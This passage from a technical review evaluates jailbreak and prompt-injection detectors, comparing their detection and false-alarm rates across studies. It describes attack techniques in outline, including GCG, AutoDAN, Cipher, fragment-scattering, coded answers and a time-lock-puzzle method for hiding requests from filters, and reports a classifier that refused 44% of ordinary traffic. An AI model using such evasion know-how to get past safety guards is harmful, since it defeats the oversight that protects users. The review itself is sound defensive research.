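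The reasoning is that an ordinary question usually leaves the model one or two likely ways to begin its answer, while a jailbreak leaves several. For example, the top token might have a probability of 0.95 after a recipe question, while three tokens might have about 0.3 each after a jailbreak. SPD can detect this difference without identifying the tokens.

Candogan and colleagues tested SPD only on attacks that had already succeeded. The benign prompts came from AlpacaEval and QNLI, a collection of short factual questions. OpenAI provides only the five highest probabilities for each token, so for its models the detector used those five from each of the first 25 tokens.

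| Target model | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 99.8% | Below 0.1% |
| Vicuna 13B | 93.7% | 11.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.2% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4 (40 attacks) | 85.0% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.2% | 13.3% |

The Llama 2 result is nearly perfect, but on every other model in the table the detector wrongly flags about one benign prompt in ten. Telling Vicuna to begin its answers to benign prompts with "Sure, here is" cut the false-alarm rate from 11.8% to 0.5%, which suggests that compliant openings don't cause these false alarms.

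SPD does badly on attacks unlike those in its training data. On Vicuna, a version trained only on GCG caught 98% of GCG's prompts and none of AutoDAN's, while a version trained only on AutoDAN caught 98.5% of AutoDAN's prompts and none of GCG's. Training on both GCG and PAIR raised the detection rate for AutoDAN to only 2.25%. SPD did better on related attacks. A version trained only on PAIR caught 84% of prompts from PAP, which wraps a request in persuasive arguments. SPD therefore seems to learn how a family of attacks changes the probabilities, rather than a general sign of a jailbreak.

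SPD can also wrongly flag benign prompts unlike those it was trained on. On Vicuna, it flagged 67.6% of a set of harmless coding prompts, compared with 0.2% on Llama 2. Adding 200 coding prompts to the training data reduced Vicuna's rate to 8.6%. Retraining takes only seconds, as Candogan and colleagues point out, but an operator first needs examples of the new attack or the new kind of harmless request.

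An operator who can access the model's internals may get better results from them. Training the same classifier on Vicuna's final-layer activations reduced false alarms to 0.25% on AlpacaEval and zero on QNLI, and raised detection of PAIR from 79% to 91%. Detection of PAP fell from 84% to 64%, but that test had only 25 prompts. The main advantage of token probabilities may be that some companies reveal them to customers but keep activations private.

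### Confidence in the first word

If a jailbreak spreads probability over more possible first tokens, the probability of the most likely one should fall. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces Free Jailbreak Detection (FJD), which flags a prompt when that probability is below a threshold.

The simplest form of reading token probabilities fails badly on some models. For AutoDAN's prompts on Vicuna 7B, the AUROC was 0.16. Since 0.5 is chance, Vicuna must usually have been more confident after a jailbreak than after a benign prompt. An attack program that searches for wording that makes the model begin with "Sure" can make "Sure" almost certain, which could explain this result.

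FJD puts a short instruction, such as "You are a good Assistant.", before the user's prompt and adjusts the temperature when calculating the probability. Chen and colleagues argue that the instruction raises confidence mainly for benign prompts, because a jailbreak draws most of the model's attention.

The temperature change is meant for overconfident models. With Llama, the top first token can have a probability close to 1 for jailbreaks and benign prompts alike, which leaves little difference to measure. A likely reason is that chat training teaches a model to use a few stock openings, so the first word is almost settled whatever comes later. Changing the temperature can reveal differences among the less likely tokens. This example uses three candidate tokens:

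| Raw scores | Top probability at T = 1 | Top probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 1 | 73.1% | 61.8% |
| 10, 8, 8 | 78.7% | 57.6% |

The second prompt has the higher confidence at a temperature of 1 but the lower confidence at 2, because both of its alternatives gain probability. Chen and colleagues find that jailbreaks tend to resemble the second row, with the remaining probability spread more evenly.

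In practice, the instruction does most of the work. The AUROC for AutoDAN's prompts on three open chat models was:

| Version | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Guanaco 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability alone | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| Temperature change only | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| Instruction only | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Both | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The instruction's content seems to matter little. On Llama 2, "Let's think step by step" worked about as well as a reminder to promote safety. David and Fomin's probes similarly gained almost as much AUROC from meaningless labels as from real ones.

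Reversing the original rule on Vicuna, so that high confidence counts as suspicious, would give an AUROC of 0.84 for AutoDAN, better than FJD's 0.80. But the reversed rule would fail on Cipher, an attack in which the attacker asks the model to communicate in code. The original rule scored 0.64 for Cipher on Vicuna, so the reversed one would score 0.36. Whether a jailbreak raises or lowers confidence depends on the attack and the model, which makes raw confidence hard to use against unknown attacks.

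The false-alarm rates are also high. The benign prompts here came from collections of conversations, reasoning problems and language-understanding tests:

| Attack and target model | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, Llama 2 7B | 99.1% | 2.4% |
| GCG, Vicuna 7B | 62.1% | 27.8% |
| AutoDAN, Llama 2 7B | 93.3% | 12.9% |
| AutoDAN, Vicuna 7B | 67.7% | 22.6% |
| Cipher, Llama 2 7B | 98.5% | 3.9% |
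| Cipher, Vicuna 7B | 83.6% | 19.6% |

A trained version replaces the instruction's words with vectors optimised on examples of GCG, AutoDAN and benign prompts. This raised the AUROC on Vicuna from 0.80 to almost 1 for AutoDAN, and from 0.86 to 0.93 for Cipher. Cipher wasn't in the training data, which suggests that the improvement isn't limited to attacks it was trained on.

### Surprise over ten tokens

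SENTRY, a detector that Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026) present in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, looks at ten tokens instead of one and needs no labelled attacks. The model writes the first ten tokens of its answer with greedy decoding. SENTRY then calculates

score = Σᵢ Rᵢ × (−ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token when the model chose it. The weight Rᵢ measures how much the sentence's meaning changes when that token is removed, scaled so that the weights add up to one. Suppose an answer has just three tokens, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 and weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The score is about 1.03, and most of it comes from the third token, which is both improbable and important.

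Rubenbauer and colleagues call this predictive entropy, but the formula uses only the probability of each chosen token. The entropy that Alshaalan and Rodrigues calculate also depends on how the rest of the probability is spread across other tokens. SENTRY is therefore closer to a perplexity filter applied to the answer.

The main test used 50 benign prompts, 50 plain harmful requests and 50 jailbreaks. The threshold was the 75th percentile of the benign scores, so about a quarter of benign prompts exceed it by design. The typical scores below are means of the middle half of the scores in each group:

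| Target model | Typical benign score | Typical jailbreak score | Detected | Flagged prompts that were successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.44 | 100% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 1.22 | 98% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.59 | 77% | 78% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 0.12 | 0.81 | 68% | 82% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.16 | 33% | 70% |

On Vicuna, jailbreaks scored slightly lower than benign prompts, so the detector caught only a third of the jailbreaks. Rubenbauer and colleagues attribute this to Vicuna's weak safety training. They also warn that searching for refusal phrases, which is how they identify successful attacks, is unreliable for Vicuna and Mistral. On Falcon3 7B, none of the 50 jailbreaks worked, and they scored well below the benign prompts.

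SENTRY had a higher detection rate than Llama Guard 3 on every model in the table except Vicuna. But Llama Guard received only the same ten tokens of each answer, which put it at a clear disadvantage because it is designed to judge whole answers.

The 50 jailbreaks also varied little, because for each model they all used the same wrapper text and only the harmful request changed. The wrapper for most models combined an unrestricted persona, a fictional code, a ban on refusal phrases and randomly inserted colour names. On the DeepSeek model, the 25th percentile, typical value and 75th percentile of the jailbreak scores were all 0.81, probably because the model opened most of its answers with the same ten tokens. A later test used 200 requests from another collection but kept the same wrappers.

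The threshold may not suit other benign prompts either. On Llama 3 8B, the 75th percentile score was 0.21 for the original 50 prompts but 0.34 for 2,000 prompts from another source. The typical score in the larger set was 0.24, so the original threshold would probably flag more than half of those prompts. Some were harmful requests that the model had answered, which may have raised the scores a little.

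### Predicting the unsafe-response ratio

Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, try to predict how an answer will end from how it begins. After the model has written k tokens, they define the risk as

Cₖ = P( J(R) = 1 | x, Sₖ )

where x is the prompt, Sₖ is the state of the answer after k tokens, R is the complete answer, and J is 1 if a judge considers that answer unsafe. With k = 0, this would be the probability that the unsafe-response ratio estimates. ProbGuard estimates it after the first few tokens, and does all its sampling of complete answers during training.

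To create a training example, Huang and colleagues stop a model after k tokens and sample 16 continuations from that point at a temperature of 1, each up to 512 tokens long. They chose 16 as a compromise between accuracy and computation. A judge model called CalibEval labels every continuation. If it labels four of the 16 unsafe, the training target is 0.25.

ProbGuard doesn't see these continuations. Its input is the prompt and the probabilities from the first k steps, prepared as follows. At each step, the system takes the 50 most likely tokens and scales their probabilities so that they add up to one. It converts each token back to text and splits that text into ProbGuard's own tokens, because models have different vocabularies. It then averages the embeddings of those pieces to get one vector eⱼ per candidate, and combines the candidates:

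z = Σⱼ p̄ⱼ eⱼ

where p̄ⱼ is the scaled probability of candidate j. Suppose the candidates are "Sure" with 0.6, "I" with 0.3 and "Sorry" with 0.1. An ordinary guard would see only the word the model picked, perhaps "Sure". ProbGuard receives a vector that is 60% "Sure", 30% "I" and 10% "Sorry", so it can take into account that the model might have refused.

A fine-tuned language model, Qwen3 8B in the main version, reads the prompt followed by k of these vectors and outputs a risk Ĉ between 0 and 1. Training minimises

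−[ C ln Ĉ + (1 − C) ln(1 − Ĉ) ]

where C is the sampled target. For a target of 0.25, this loss is smallest when the prediction is also 0.25, so the model learns to output a probability instead of a yes or no.

The training data came from 3,000 harmful prompts, with openings of 5 to 15 tokens. The tests used 1,000 other prompts from each of three collections, three target models and openings of ten tokens. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the sampled target, so lower is better. The table compares ProbGuard with the best of 13 other methods in each setting:

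| Target model | Prompt collection | ProbGuard | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | PKU | 0.0141 | 0.1151 |
| Qwen3 8B | WildGuard | 0.0215 | 0.1172 |
| Qwen3 8B | S-Eval | 0.0563 | 0.2112 |
| Llama 3 8B | PKU | 0.0227 | 0.0881 |
| Llama 3 8B | WildGuard | 0.0328 | 0.0838 |
| Llama 3 8B | S-Eval | 0.0690 | 0.1338 |
| Gemma 2 9B | PKU | 0.0043 | 0.0101 |
| Gemma 2 9B | WildGuard | 0.0117 | 0.0391 |
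| Gemma 2 9B | S-Eval | 0.0272 | 0.0697 |

A score of 0.0141 corresponds to a typical error of about 12 percentage points, compared with 34 points for a score of 0.1151. Huang and colleagues also report the expected calibration error, which groups predictions of similar size and compares each group's average prediction with its average target. ProbGuard had the lowest calibration error in eight of the nine settings. Another method, ShieldHead, did slightly better on S-Eval with Llama 3.

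The comparison favours ProbGuard, however, because CalibEval's labels determine both ProbGuard's training targets and the scores in the test. Judges disagree a lot about what is unsafe. On a set of answers from PKU, CalibEval matched the collection's own labels 94.3% of the time, while GPT-5 matched them 79.1% of the time and flagged 41.4% of the answers labelled safe. A rival guard with a standard closer to GPT-5's would get a poor Brier score even if it predicted the rest of the answer well. Most of the rivals also learned to classify text as safe or unsafe rather than to forecast a proportion.

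### Attacks stopped and false alarms unmeasured

The attack test is less exposed to this problem, because GPT-5 judged the answers. Huang and colleagues ran six attack programs, including GCG and PAIR, against Qwen3 8B with 100 requests each from AdvBench and HarmBench. Every defence had to decide after ten tokens. The table shows the average share of attacks that succeeded:

| Defence | AdvBench | HarmBench |
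|---|---|---|
| None | 53.83% | 37.83% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.67% | 1.17% |
| XGuard | 6.83% | 0.67% |
| ProbGuard, 0.6 billion parameters | 2.83% | 2.83% |
| ProbGuard, 8 billion parameters | 0.83% | 0.67% |

With no defence, 323 of 600 attacks succeeded on AdvBench and 227 of 600 on HarmBench. The larger ProbGuard let through five on AdvBench and four on HarmBench. But XGuard, which reads ordinary text, also let through only four on HarmBench, and Llama Guard 3 let through seven.

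These figures are hard to interpret because Huang and colleagues report no false-alarm rate on benign prompts. The 5.8% rate they do give is how often CalibEval mislabels safe answers, and CalibEval only supplies the training targets. They set each method's threshold to maximise its F1 score on part of the PKU collection, so the methods may have very different false-alarm rates.

The low Brier scores show that, at least for prompts like those in the three collections, ProbGuard can predict when a model is likely to answer safely and doesn't just rate every prompt as high risk. But all 3,000 training prompts were harmful, so ProbGuard wasn't trained on ordinary requests, such as those for recipes or help with code. The published tests don't show whether it handles these well.

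### The chosen tokens do nearly as well

The central claim for ProbGuard is that a model's probabilities contain useful information that its chosen words don't. One experiment tests this directly. Huang and colleagues trained another version with the same targets, but gave it only the tokens that the model actually chose. Both versions trained on answers from Qwen3 8B, and the test used the PKU prompts:

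| Target model | Brier, chosen tokens | Brier, top 50 tokens | Calibration error, chosen tokens | Calibration error, top 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0159 | 0.0141 | 0.0179 | 0.0249 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0286 | 0.0227 | 0.0409 | 0.0275 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0055 | 0.0043 | 0.0058 | 0.0070 |

On Qwen3, using the token probabilities lowers the Brier score by only 11% and worsens the calibration error. The best other method scored 0.1151 on the same prompts, so the version that uses only the chosen tokens already achieves about 98% of ProbGuard's improvement over that method. Nearly all of the improvement must therefore come from training the guard to predict sampled risk by CalibEval's standard.

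The probabilities help more on Llama 3 and Gemma 2, where they lower the Brier score by about a fifth. Neither model supplied training data for this experiment, so the probabilities may make the guard easier to transfer to a new model. But the calibration error is again slightly worse on Gemma.

Both versions also get the prompt as input, and Huang and colleagues don't compare them with a version that gets only the prompt. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the prediction comes from the answer. Lengthening the opening from five tokens to 20 lowered the larger ProbGuard's Brier score only from 0.0174 to 0.0157, so most of the useful information must already be in the prompt and the first five tokens.

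### The same opening can lead to different answers

There is also a limit to what first-token probabilities can reveal by themselves. In *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, Zhou and Wang (2026) separate the probability of an opening from the risk of what follows. For a prompt x and a first token v, they define the branch risk as

hₓ(v) = P( J(Y) = 1 | x, Y₁ = v )

where Y is the complete answer and Y₁ is its first token. If π(v | x) is the probability that the model starts with v, the overall chance of an unsafe answer is

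p = Σᵥ π(v | x) hₓ(v)

A detector can immediately read π(v | x), the probability that an answer to prompt x starts with token v, but it needs complete answers to estimate hₓ(v), the probability that an answer starting with v is unsafe. Suppose a model starts with "Sure" 90% of the time and "Sorry" 10% of the time, both for a recipe question and for a request to write a scam email. Neither opening leads to an unsafe answer to the recipe question, so the overall probability of an unsafe answer, p, is 0. For the scam request, "Sure" might lead to an unsafe answer 80% of the time and "Sorry" never, which makes p = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The probabilities of the openings alone can't distinguish the two prompts.

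MULI gives each token one fixed weight for all prompts, so it can't represent this difference directly and has to rely on other tokens whose probabilities do change with the subject. ProbGuard can in principle learn the difference because it also takes the prompt as input.

Zhou and Wang measure branch risk by sampling 100 continuations from each of the model's 100 most likely first tokens, which gives 10,000 answers per prompt. They do this for 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, each in its plain form and under nine disguises, on two Gemma models and a Qwen model. This takes far too much computation for a detector, but it can show what a quicker method would miss.

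Researchers found that a prompt can look safe when the most likely opening of the model's answer never leads to harmful text, even though another likely opening does at least half the time. A single greedy answer would miss this risk. First-token probabilities would show that the other opening is possible, but not that it is dangerous.

Jailbreaks changed the openings in three ways. Some led to an opening that was already dangerous for the plain request. Others led to an opening that was fairly safe for the plain request but became dangerous in the disguised one. In the remaining cases, the most likely opening after the jailbreak wasn't among the top 100 for the plain request. Zhou and Wang conclude that a fixed list of tokens may be unreliable across prompts. The second case is a particular problem for a detector with fixed token weights, because the risk of an opening can rise without any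 change in its probability.

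## Does the answer reveal anything the prompt does not?

Response guards and draft-based detectors rely on the assumption that a model's answer helps in judging the prompt. But the model computes the answer from the prompt, so a good enough classifier could in principle judge the prompt just as well without the answer. Both arguments have merit, and the disagreement is mostly about how capable the guard is compared with the model it protects.

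### Disguised requests and plain answers

Some prompts are ambiguous. *PROOD* (Tint, 2025) gives the example "How can I kill a child", which could be about violence or about a child process, a program started by another program. If the answer lists operating-system commands, the model interpreted the question as being about computing.

Cunningham and colleagues found that some jailbreaks got past Anthropic's earlier guards by scattering pieces of a harmful request through a long, harmless text and having the model reassemble them. A classifier that reads only the prompt may not recognise the pieces, but these attacks often became detectable once the model began to answer, because the reassembled text resembled ciphers that a classifier had learned to block.

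Attackers can disguise the answer too. Some told the model to replace chemical names with innocent terms such as "food flavorings", so the answer looked harmless by itself. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that such an answer is easier to recognise as harmful when it is read with the prompt that set up the code than when it is read alone.

*DecipherGuard* (2025) applied ten jailbreak techniques to 1,879 unsafe prompts, which lowered Llama Guard's detection rate from 81.64% to 57.48%. The paper's own guard, designed to decipher such prompts, did better than existing guards, so the prompts must have contained some of the information that Llama Guard missed.

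### What a perfect reader could learn from the prompt

Let I be the sender's intent, x the prompt and y the model's answer. The sender's intent can affect the answer only through the prompt, so

P(I | x, y) = P(I | x)

A reader who could infer everything the prompt reveals about intent would learn nothing more about it from any number of answers, from any model.

The answer does add information about harm. If a jailbreak works in half of the sampled answers, even a perfect classifier that sees only the prompt can predict only a 50% chance of harm, while a response guard can check the answer the model gave. Predicting that 50% also requires knowing about the target model, because a prompt that works on one model may fail on another.

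Real guards can miss information in a prompt because some information takes a lot of computation to extract. For example, the product of two large primes determines both primes, but finding them can be extremely slow. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) points out that a guard has to use less computation than the model it protects, since otherwise the operator could use the guard as the main model. This makes it possible to write prompts that the main model can decode but the guard can't.

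More capable guards seem to classify prompts more accurately. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained Anthropic's first classifiers of this kind at five model sizes. Larger classifiers caught more jailbreaks at the same limit on false alarms, and the larger prompt classifiers also lost less accuracy on unfamiliar attacks. But matching the target model's capability isn't enough by itself. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) used a second copy of the target model as a prompt filter, which blocked nearly all prompts from some kinds of attack but let through many from others.

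Disguises also give the attacker worse answers, because the target has to do the decoding as well as the task. Cunningham and colleagues tested two disguises on Claude Opus 4 with difficult science questions, and its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. More capable models will probably lose less accuracy.

### A theorem about fast filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that a capability gap between the filter and the model can make prompt filtering impossible. The proof assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model, that harmless prompts vary a great deal, and that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but slow to solve, even with many processors in parallel.

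The puzzle in their proof starts with two secret primes, p and q, and publishes their product n. Its solution is

r^(2^t) mod n

where r is a random number, t sets the difficulty, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Cryptographers believe that anyone who doesn't know the primes has to square r repeatedly, t times in a row. The puzzle's creator can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

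For example, take p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10. The exponent is 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so the creator only has to calculate 2⁴ = 16. Someone without the primes would square ten times, getting 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. With very large primes and a large t, the shortcut saves an enormous amount of work.

In the proof, the attacker uses the puzzle's solution to encrypt a harmful request. A language model then writes an ordinary-looking prompt, using the puzzle and the encrypted request as the random numbers that choose its words. These numbers look random to anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, so the prompt looks like a harmless one. This works only if harmless prompts vary, because if they were all the same greeting, for instance, there would be no room for a hidden message.

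Ball and colleagues show that, for any such source of harmless prompts, there is a model that recovers the hidden request and answers it but behaves normally on almost all harmless prompts. A filter much faster than this model can do little better than guess which prompts contain a hidden request.

The model in the proof is contrived, because it is designed to extract the message, solve the puzzle and obey. Ball and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that seemingly artificial flaws have led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. The theorem rules out a fast prompt filter that works for every possible model. It doesn't show that today's chatbots have this weakness, and the disguises people use in practice are much easier to decode than strong encryption.

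The theorem also does not rule out effective response guards. Once the model has recovered the hidden request, it answers almost exactly as it would answer the plain request, so a guard that recognises harmful answers could block the response without solving the puzzle.

Ball and colleagues prove a separate result about output filters, which applies even to filters that use more computation than the model, but it concerns harm that is hard to recognise. In the proof, whether an answer is harmful depends on a puzzle hidden inside it. A more realistic example of such harm is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, so the result does not rule out catching a bomb recipe in plain English.

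### What a weak draft model can't show

The theorem also applies to a draft model, because its answers are generated from the prompt before the target runs. If the draft model and its guard together run much faster than the target, they are another fast prompt filter, no matter how many drafts they use.

Small draft models also struggle with disguised requests in practice. Llama Guard 2, which reads the prompt anyway, has 64 times as many parameters as OPT-125M, the draft model Cai and colleagues used. The draft model therefore probably rarely decodes a request that the guard can't.

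Drafts may still help because some guards are better at classifying answers than prompts. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) gave four guards the same texts twice, once as the user's prompt and once as the model's answer. All four did better when the text was presented as an answer, and WildGuard's AUROC rose by an average of 0.32. The texts were cases to check against rules, not jailbreaks, but a similar effect could explain part of the improvement that Cai and colleagues measured, even if the drafts contained no new information.

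Without seeing any answers, Llama Guard 2 caught 71.6% of the AutoDAN prompts written against Llama 3 70B. Using the answers as well could therefore add at most 28.4 percentage points to the detection rate.

### Guards that read the prompt and the answer

Tint's detector, PROOD, combines the prompt with at most 20 tokens of the target's answer. Llama 3 first writes 200 prompts that fit a description such as "harmful or illegal" and 200 that don't, then answers them all. An encoder turns each prompt and each answer into a vector, and PROOD joins the two into a longer vector z. It fits a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, to each group of examples and scores a new pair as

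Λ = log( p₊(z) / p₋(z) )

where p₊ is the density for examples that fit the description and p₋ is the density for those that don't. PROOD recalculates the score after each token. It flags the prompt if the score exceeds about 4.6, which corresponds to a probability of 99%, and passes it if the score falls below −4.6. A prompt that is still undecided after 20 tokens also passes.

On AdvBench, PROOD had an F1 score of 0.934, compared with 0.871 for COOD, a detector that uses only the prompt. The two also score their vectors differently, so the answers may not account for the whole gap. COOD's other results are inconsistent with each other. Tint reports a false-alarm rate of 7.8% when COOD catches 95% of the attacks, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.95 × 0.922 = 0.876, but the reported AUROC is 0.821.

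Anthropic's tests are more informative because hundreds of people were invited to attack the guards, with cash rewards for success. Sharma and colleagues took a random tenth of the prompts from this exercise and tested them with different protections:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Safety training only | About 14% |
| Safety training and a prompt classifier | 2% |
| Safety training, a prompt classifier and an answer classifier | 0.5% |

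The prompt classifier stopped about six-sevenths of the attacks that got past the safety training, and the answer classifier stopped three-quarters of the rest. Most of the protection came from reading the prompt. But this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, and a prompt classifier lenient enough to use might leave more attacks for the answer classifier to catch. Some of the improvement from adding the answer classifier may also come simply from having a second chance to flag each attack.

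That answer classifier didn't see the prompt, so coded answers could get past it. Cunningham and colleagues compared this older design with their single classifier, which sees the prompt and the answer together. They set both systems to refuse the same share of ordinary conversations. The single classifier was a prompt classifier with no special retraining.

Attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the old system in 695,000 attempts, and two in the new one in 226,000. The rate roughly halved, from 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand attempts, but chance could explain the drop. At the old rate, 226,000 attempts would produce about four vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer about one time in five. The new system also used a larger model to check the answers, which took about 50% more compute, so context may not explain the whole improvement.

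A guard can also narrow the capability gap by using the target's own activations. Ball and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this approach because it is about external filters. Anthropic's later system runs a probe on these activations throughout the exchange and sends suspicious cases to a separate classifier. The probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's than two such classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in the complete system in about 198,000 attempts.

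### Harmful prompts usually get safer answers

*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) compared the harmfulness of prompts and their answers. Trained annotators wrote 1,250 prompts about sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm, ranging from safe to highly harmful. With content filters turned off, GPT-4 answered 289 of them and GPT-5.1 the rest. People rated the severity of each prompt and each answer separately on a four-point scale.

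The answer was less harmful than the prompt in 61% of the pairs, equally harmful in 36% and more harmful in 3%. The 36% is easy to misread, because most of those pairs were safe prompts with safe answers. The published rates imply these counts:

| | Safe answer | Harmful answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe prompt | 364 | 32 | 396 |
| Harmful prompt | 745 | 109 | 854 |

A guard that flagged every prompt people rated harmful would catch 109 of the 141 harmful answers, or 77%, but only 13% of the flagged prompts would have harmful answers. Even a guard that matched human judgment of the prompt would therefore poorly predict whether these models' answers are harmful.

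The 32 harmful answers to safe prompts are the clearest cases of an answer revealing something that the prompt's rating didn't. The model had added harmful detail that nobody asked for. But 29 of these answers were in the lowest harmful category and three were in the middle one. All seven answers in the highest category followed prompts already rated harmful.

These prompts weren't jailbreaks, so the study can't show how much an answer reveals about a disguised request. The annotators also chose the mix of safe and harmful prompts, which would be different in real traffic.

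Answers were harder to classify than prompts, at least for general-purpose models following written instructions. GPT-5 caught 92% of the harmful labels on prompts but only 48% of those on answers. Its precision, the share of its flags that were correct, fell from 82% to 23%. Precision was low partly because harmful answers are rare, but rarity alone doesn't explain why GPT-5 missed about half of them. Many mistakes involved educational explanations or alarming words in a safe context. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* found the opposite difference in difficulty between prompts and answers, perhaps because it tested specialised guards on identical texts, while the prompts and answers here were different texts.

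### Attempted attacks and successful ones

Flagging the 745 harmful prompts that received safe answers is correct if a guard is meant to detect harmful intent, but a false alarm if it is meant to detect harmful effects.

Cai and colleagues count every jailbreak prompt as an attack, even if the target refuses it. A response guard that correctly passes the refusal therefore gets a miss. The invented example below has 100 jailbreaks, of which the target refuses 60 and answers 40 harmfully:

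| | Prompt guard | Response guard |
|---|---|---|
| Refused jailbreaks flagged | 42 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Successful jailbreaks flagged | 28 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Miss rate, all attempts | 30% | 64% |
| Miss rate, successful jailbreaks only | 30% | 10% |

The prompt guard looks much better when every attempt counts, yet it lets through 12 harmful answers, compared with four for the response guard.

This scoring probably explains part of the draft detector's advantage over Llama Guard 2 when that guard checked the target's full answer. The draft detector is scored as correct when it flags a failed attack, and it treats the draft model's refusals as warning signs, whereas Llama Guard 2 is scored as wrong when it passes a refusal by the target. Cai and colleagues also kept the attack programs running to collect prompts from every round, which may have added many failed attacks. A comparison limited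 to successful attacks would show which detector stops more harmful output.

One solution is to label attempts and harmful content separately. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) does this, then marks a conversation as positive if either label is positive. The combined label still penalises a response guard for passing a refusal, but one can calculate both miss rates from the separate labels.

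Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, show how much this distinction can matter. They tested five methods that use a model's internal signals to detect prompt injections. For each of two models, they compared 2,000 attacks with 1,000 harmless inputs and calculated separate scores for attacks that the model followed and attacks that it didn't. PIShield is a probe trained to recognise that an injection is present. Attention Tracker measures how far the model's attention shifts away from the user's original instruction. Their AUROCs were:

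| Model and attacks | PIShield | Attention Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, successful | 0.637 | 0.949 |
| Qwen 3.6, failed | 0.898 | 0.691 |
| Qwen 3.6, all | 0.793 | 0.794 |
| Gemma 4, successful | 0.821 | 0.887 |
| Gemma 4, failed | 0.980 | 0.636 |
| Gemma 4, all | 0.935 | 0.707 |

On Qwen, the overall scores are almost identical, although the methods are good at detecting different attacks. The tie depends on 40% of the attacks having succeeded. If 10% had succeeded, with the scores on successful and failed attacks unchanged, PIShield would have led by 0.87 to 0.72.

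Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious injection is easy for the model to recognise and reject, while a subtler one may go unrecognised and influence the answer. The successful and failed attacks may also differ in wording, length or type, which could explain some of the gap.

Neither method needs the answer, so Attention Tracker's results suggest that the target's processing of the prompt can already indicate whether an attack will succeed. Gupta and Tembey describe similar evidence from BASIS, another 2026 study. A probe trained to detect injections did so perfectly but predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.707. A probe trained to predict success reached 0.953, also before the model started its answer.

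## Which benign prompts set the baseline, and how many false alarms follow

Every output-based detector compares a prompt's outputs with a benign baseline, so its false-alarm rate depends on which harmless prompts the baseline includes.

The ordinary requests that Cai and colleagues took from the Just-Eval collection probably rarely touch on forbidden subjects. For Gradient Cuff, Hu and colleagues used prompts that real users had sent to Chatbot Arena, after removing very short prompts, prompts that weren't instructions, and everything the site's operators had flagged as toxic. The toxicity filter keeps attacks out of the benign set, but it probably also removes harmless questions about drugs, sex or violence, which are the most likely to cause false alarms.

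### Benign prompts on forbidden subjects

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) show in *What Intermediate Layers Know* how much the choice of benign prompts can matter. Like Alshaalan and Rodrigues's detector, their method tracks the model's entropy from token to token through the prompt, but it estimates the probabilities from a middle layer of the model instead of the last one. It samples no answers. On Llama and Qwen, the score is the share of steps at which entropy falls, so a prompt whose entropy falls at 12 of 20 steps scores 0.6. On Gemma, the score is the share of steps at which entropy rises.

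The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench and a similar collection called StrongREJECT. The table gives the average AUROC against two sets of benign prompts:

| Model | UltraChat and WildJailbreak | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.759 | 0.436 |

UltraChat consists mostly of routine requests to an assistant. JailbreakBench's benign prompts are deliberately close to forbidden subjects. One asks how to dispose of hazardous medical waste, and another how to approach the immigration authorities after overstaying a visa. Some of the benign labels are debatable. One prompt with that label requests an email that asks a user for login credentials, and flagging it is arguably not a false alarm.

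Nikolenko and colleagues attribute the drop to overlap between the benign and harmful prompts, but even complete overlap would only lower the AUROC to 0.5. With StrongREJECT as the harmful set, Llama's AUROC fell to 0.09, which means that the benign prompt scored as more harmful in about nine of every ten pairs of benign and harmful prompts. The score must therefore also respond to something besides harm, possibly prompt length. The researchers list length among the things that affect entropy and leave a comparison with a length-based detector to future work.

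Nikolenko and colleagues also argue that the drop doesn't imply more false alarms in typical use, where most benign prompts are routine. That argument is reasonable for the average user but much less so for a hospital whose staff often ask about medical waste.

### Thresholds that don't carry over to real users

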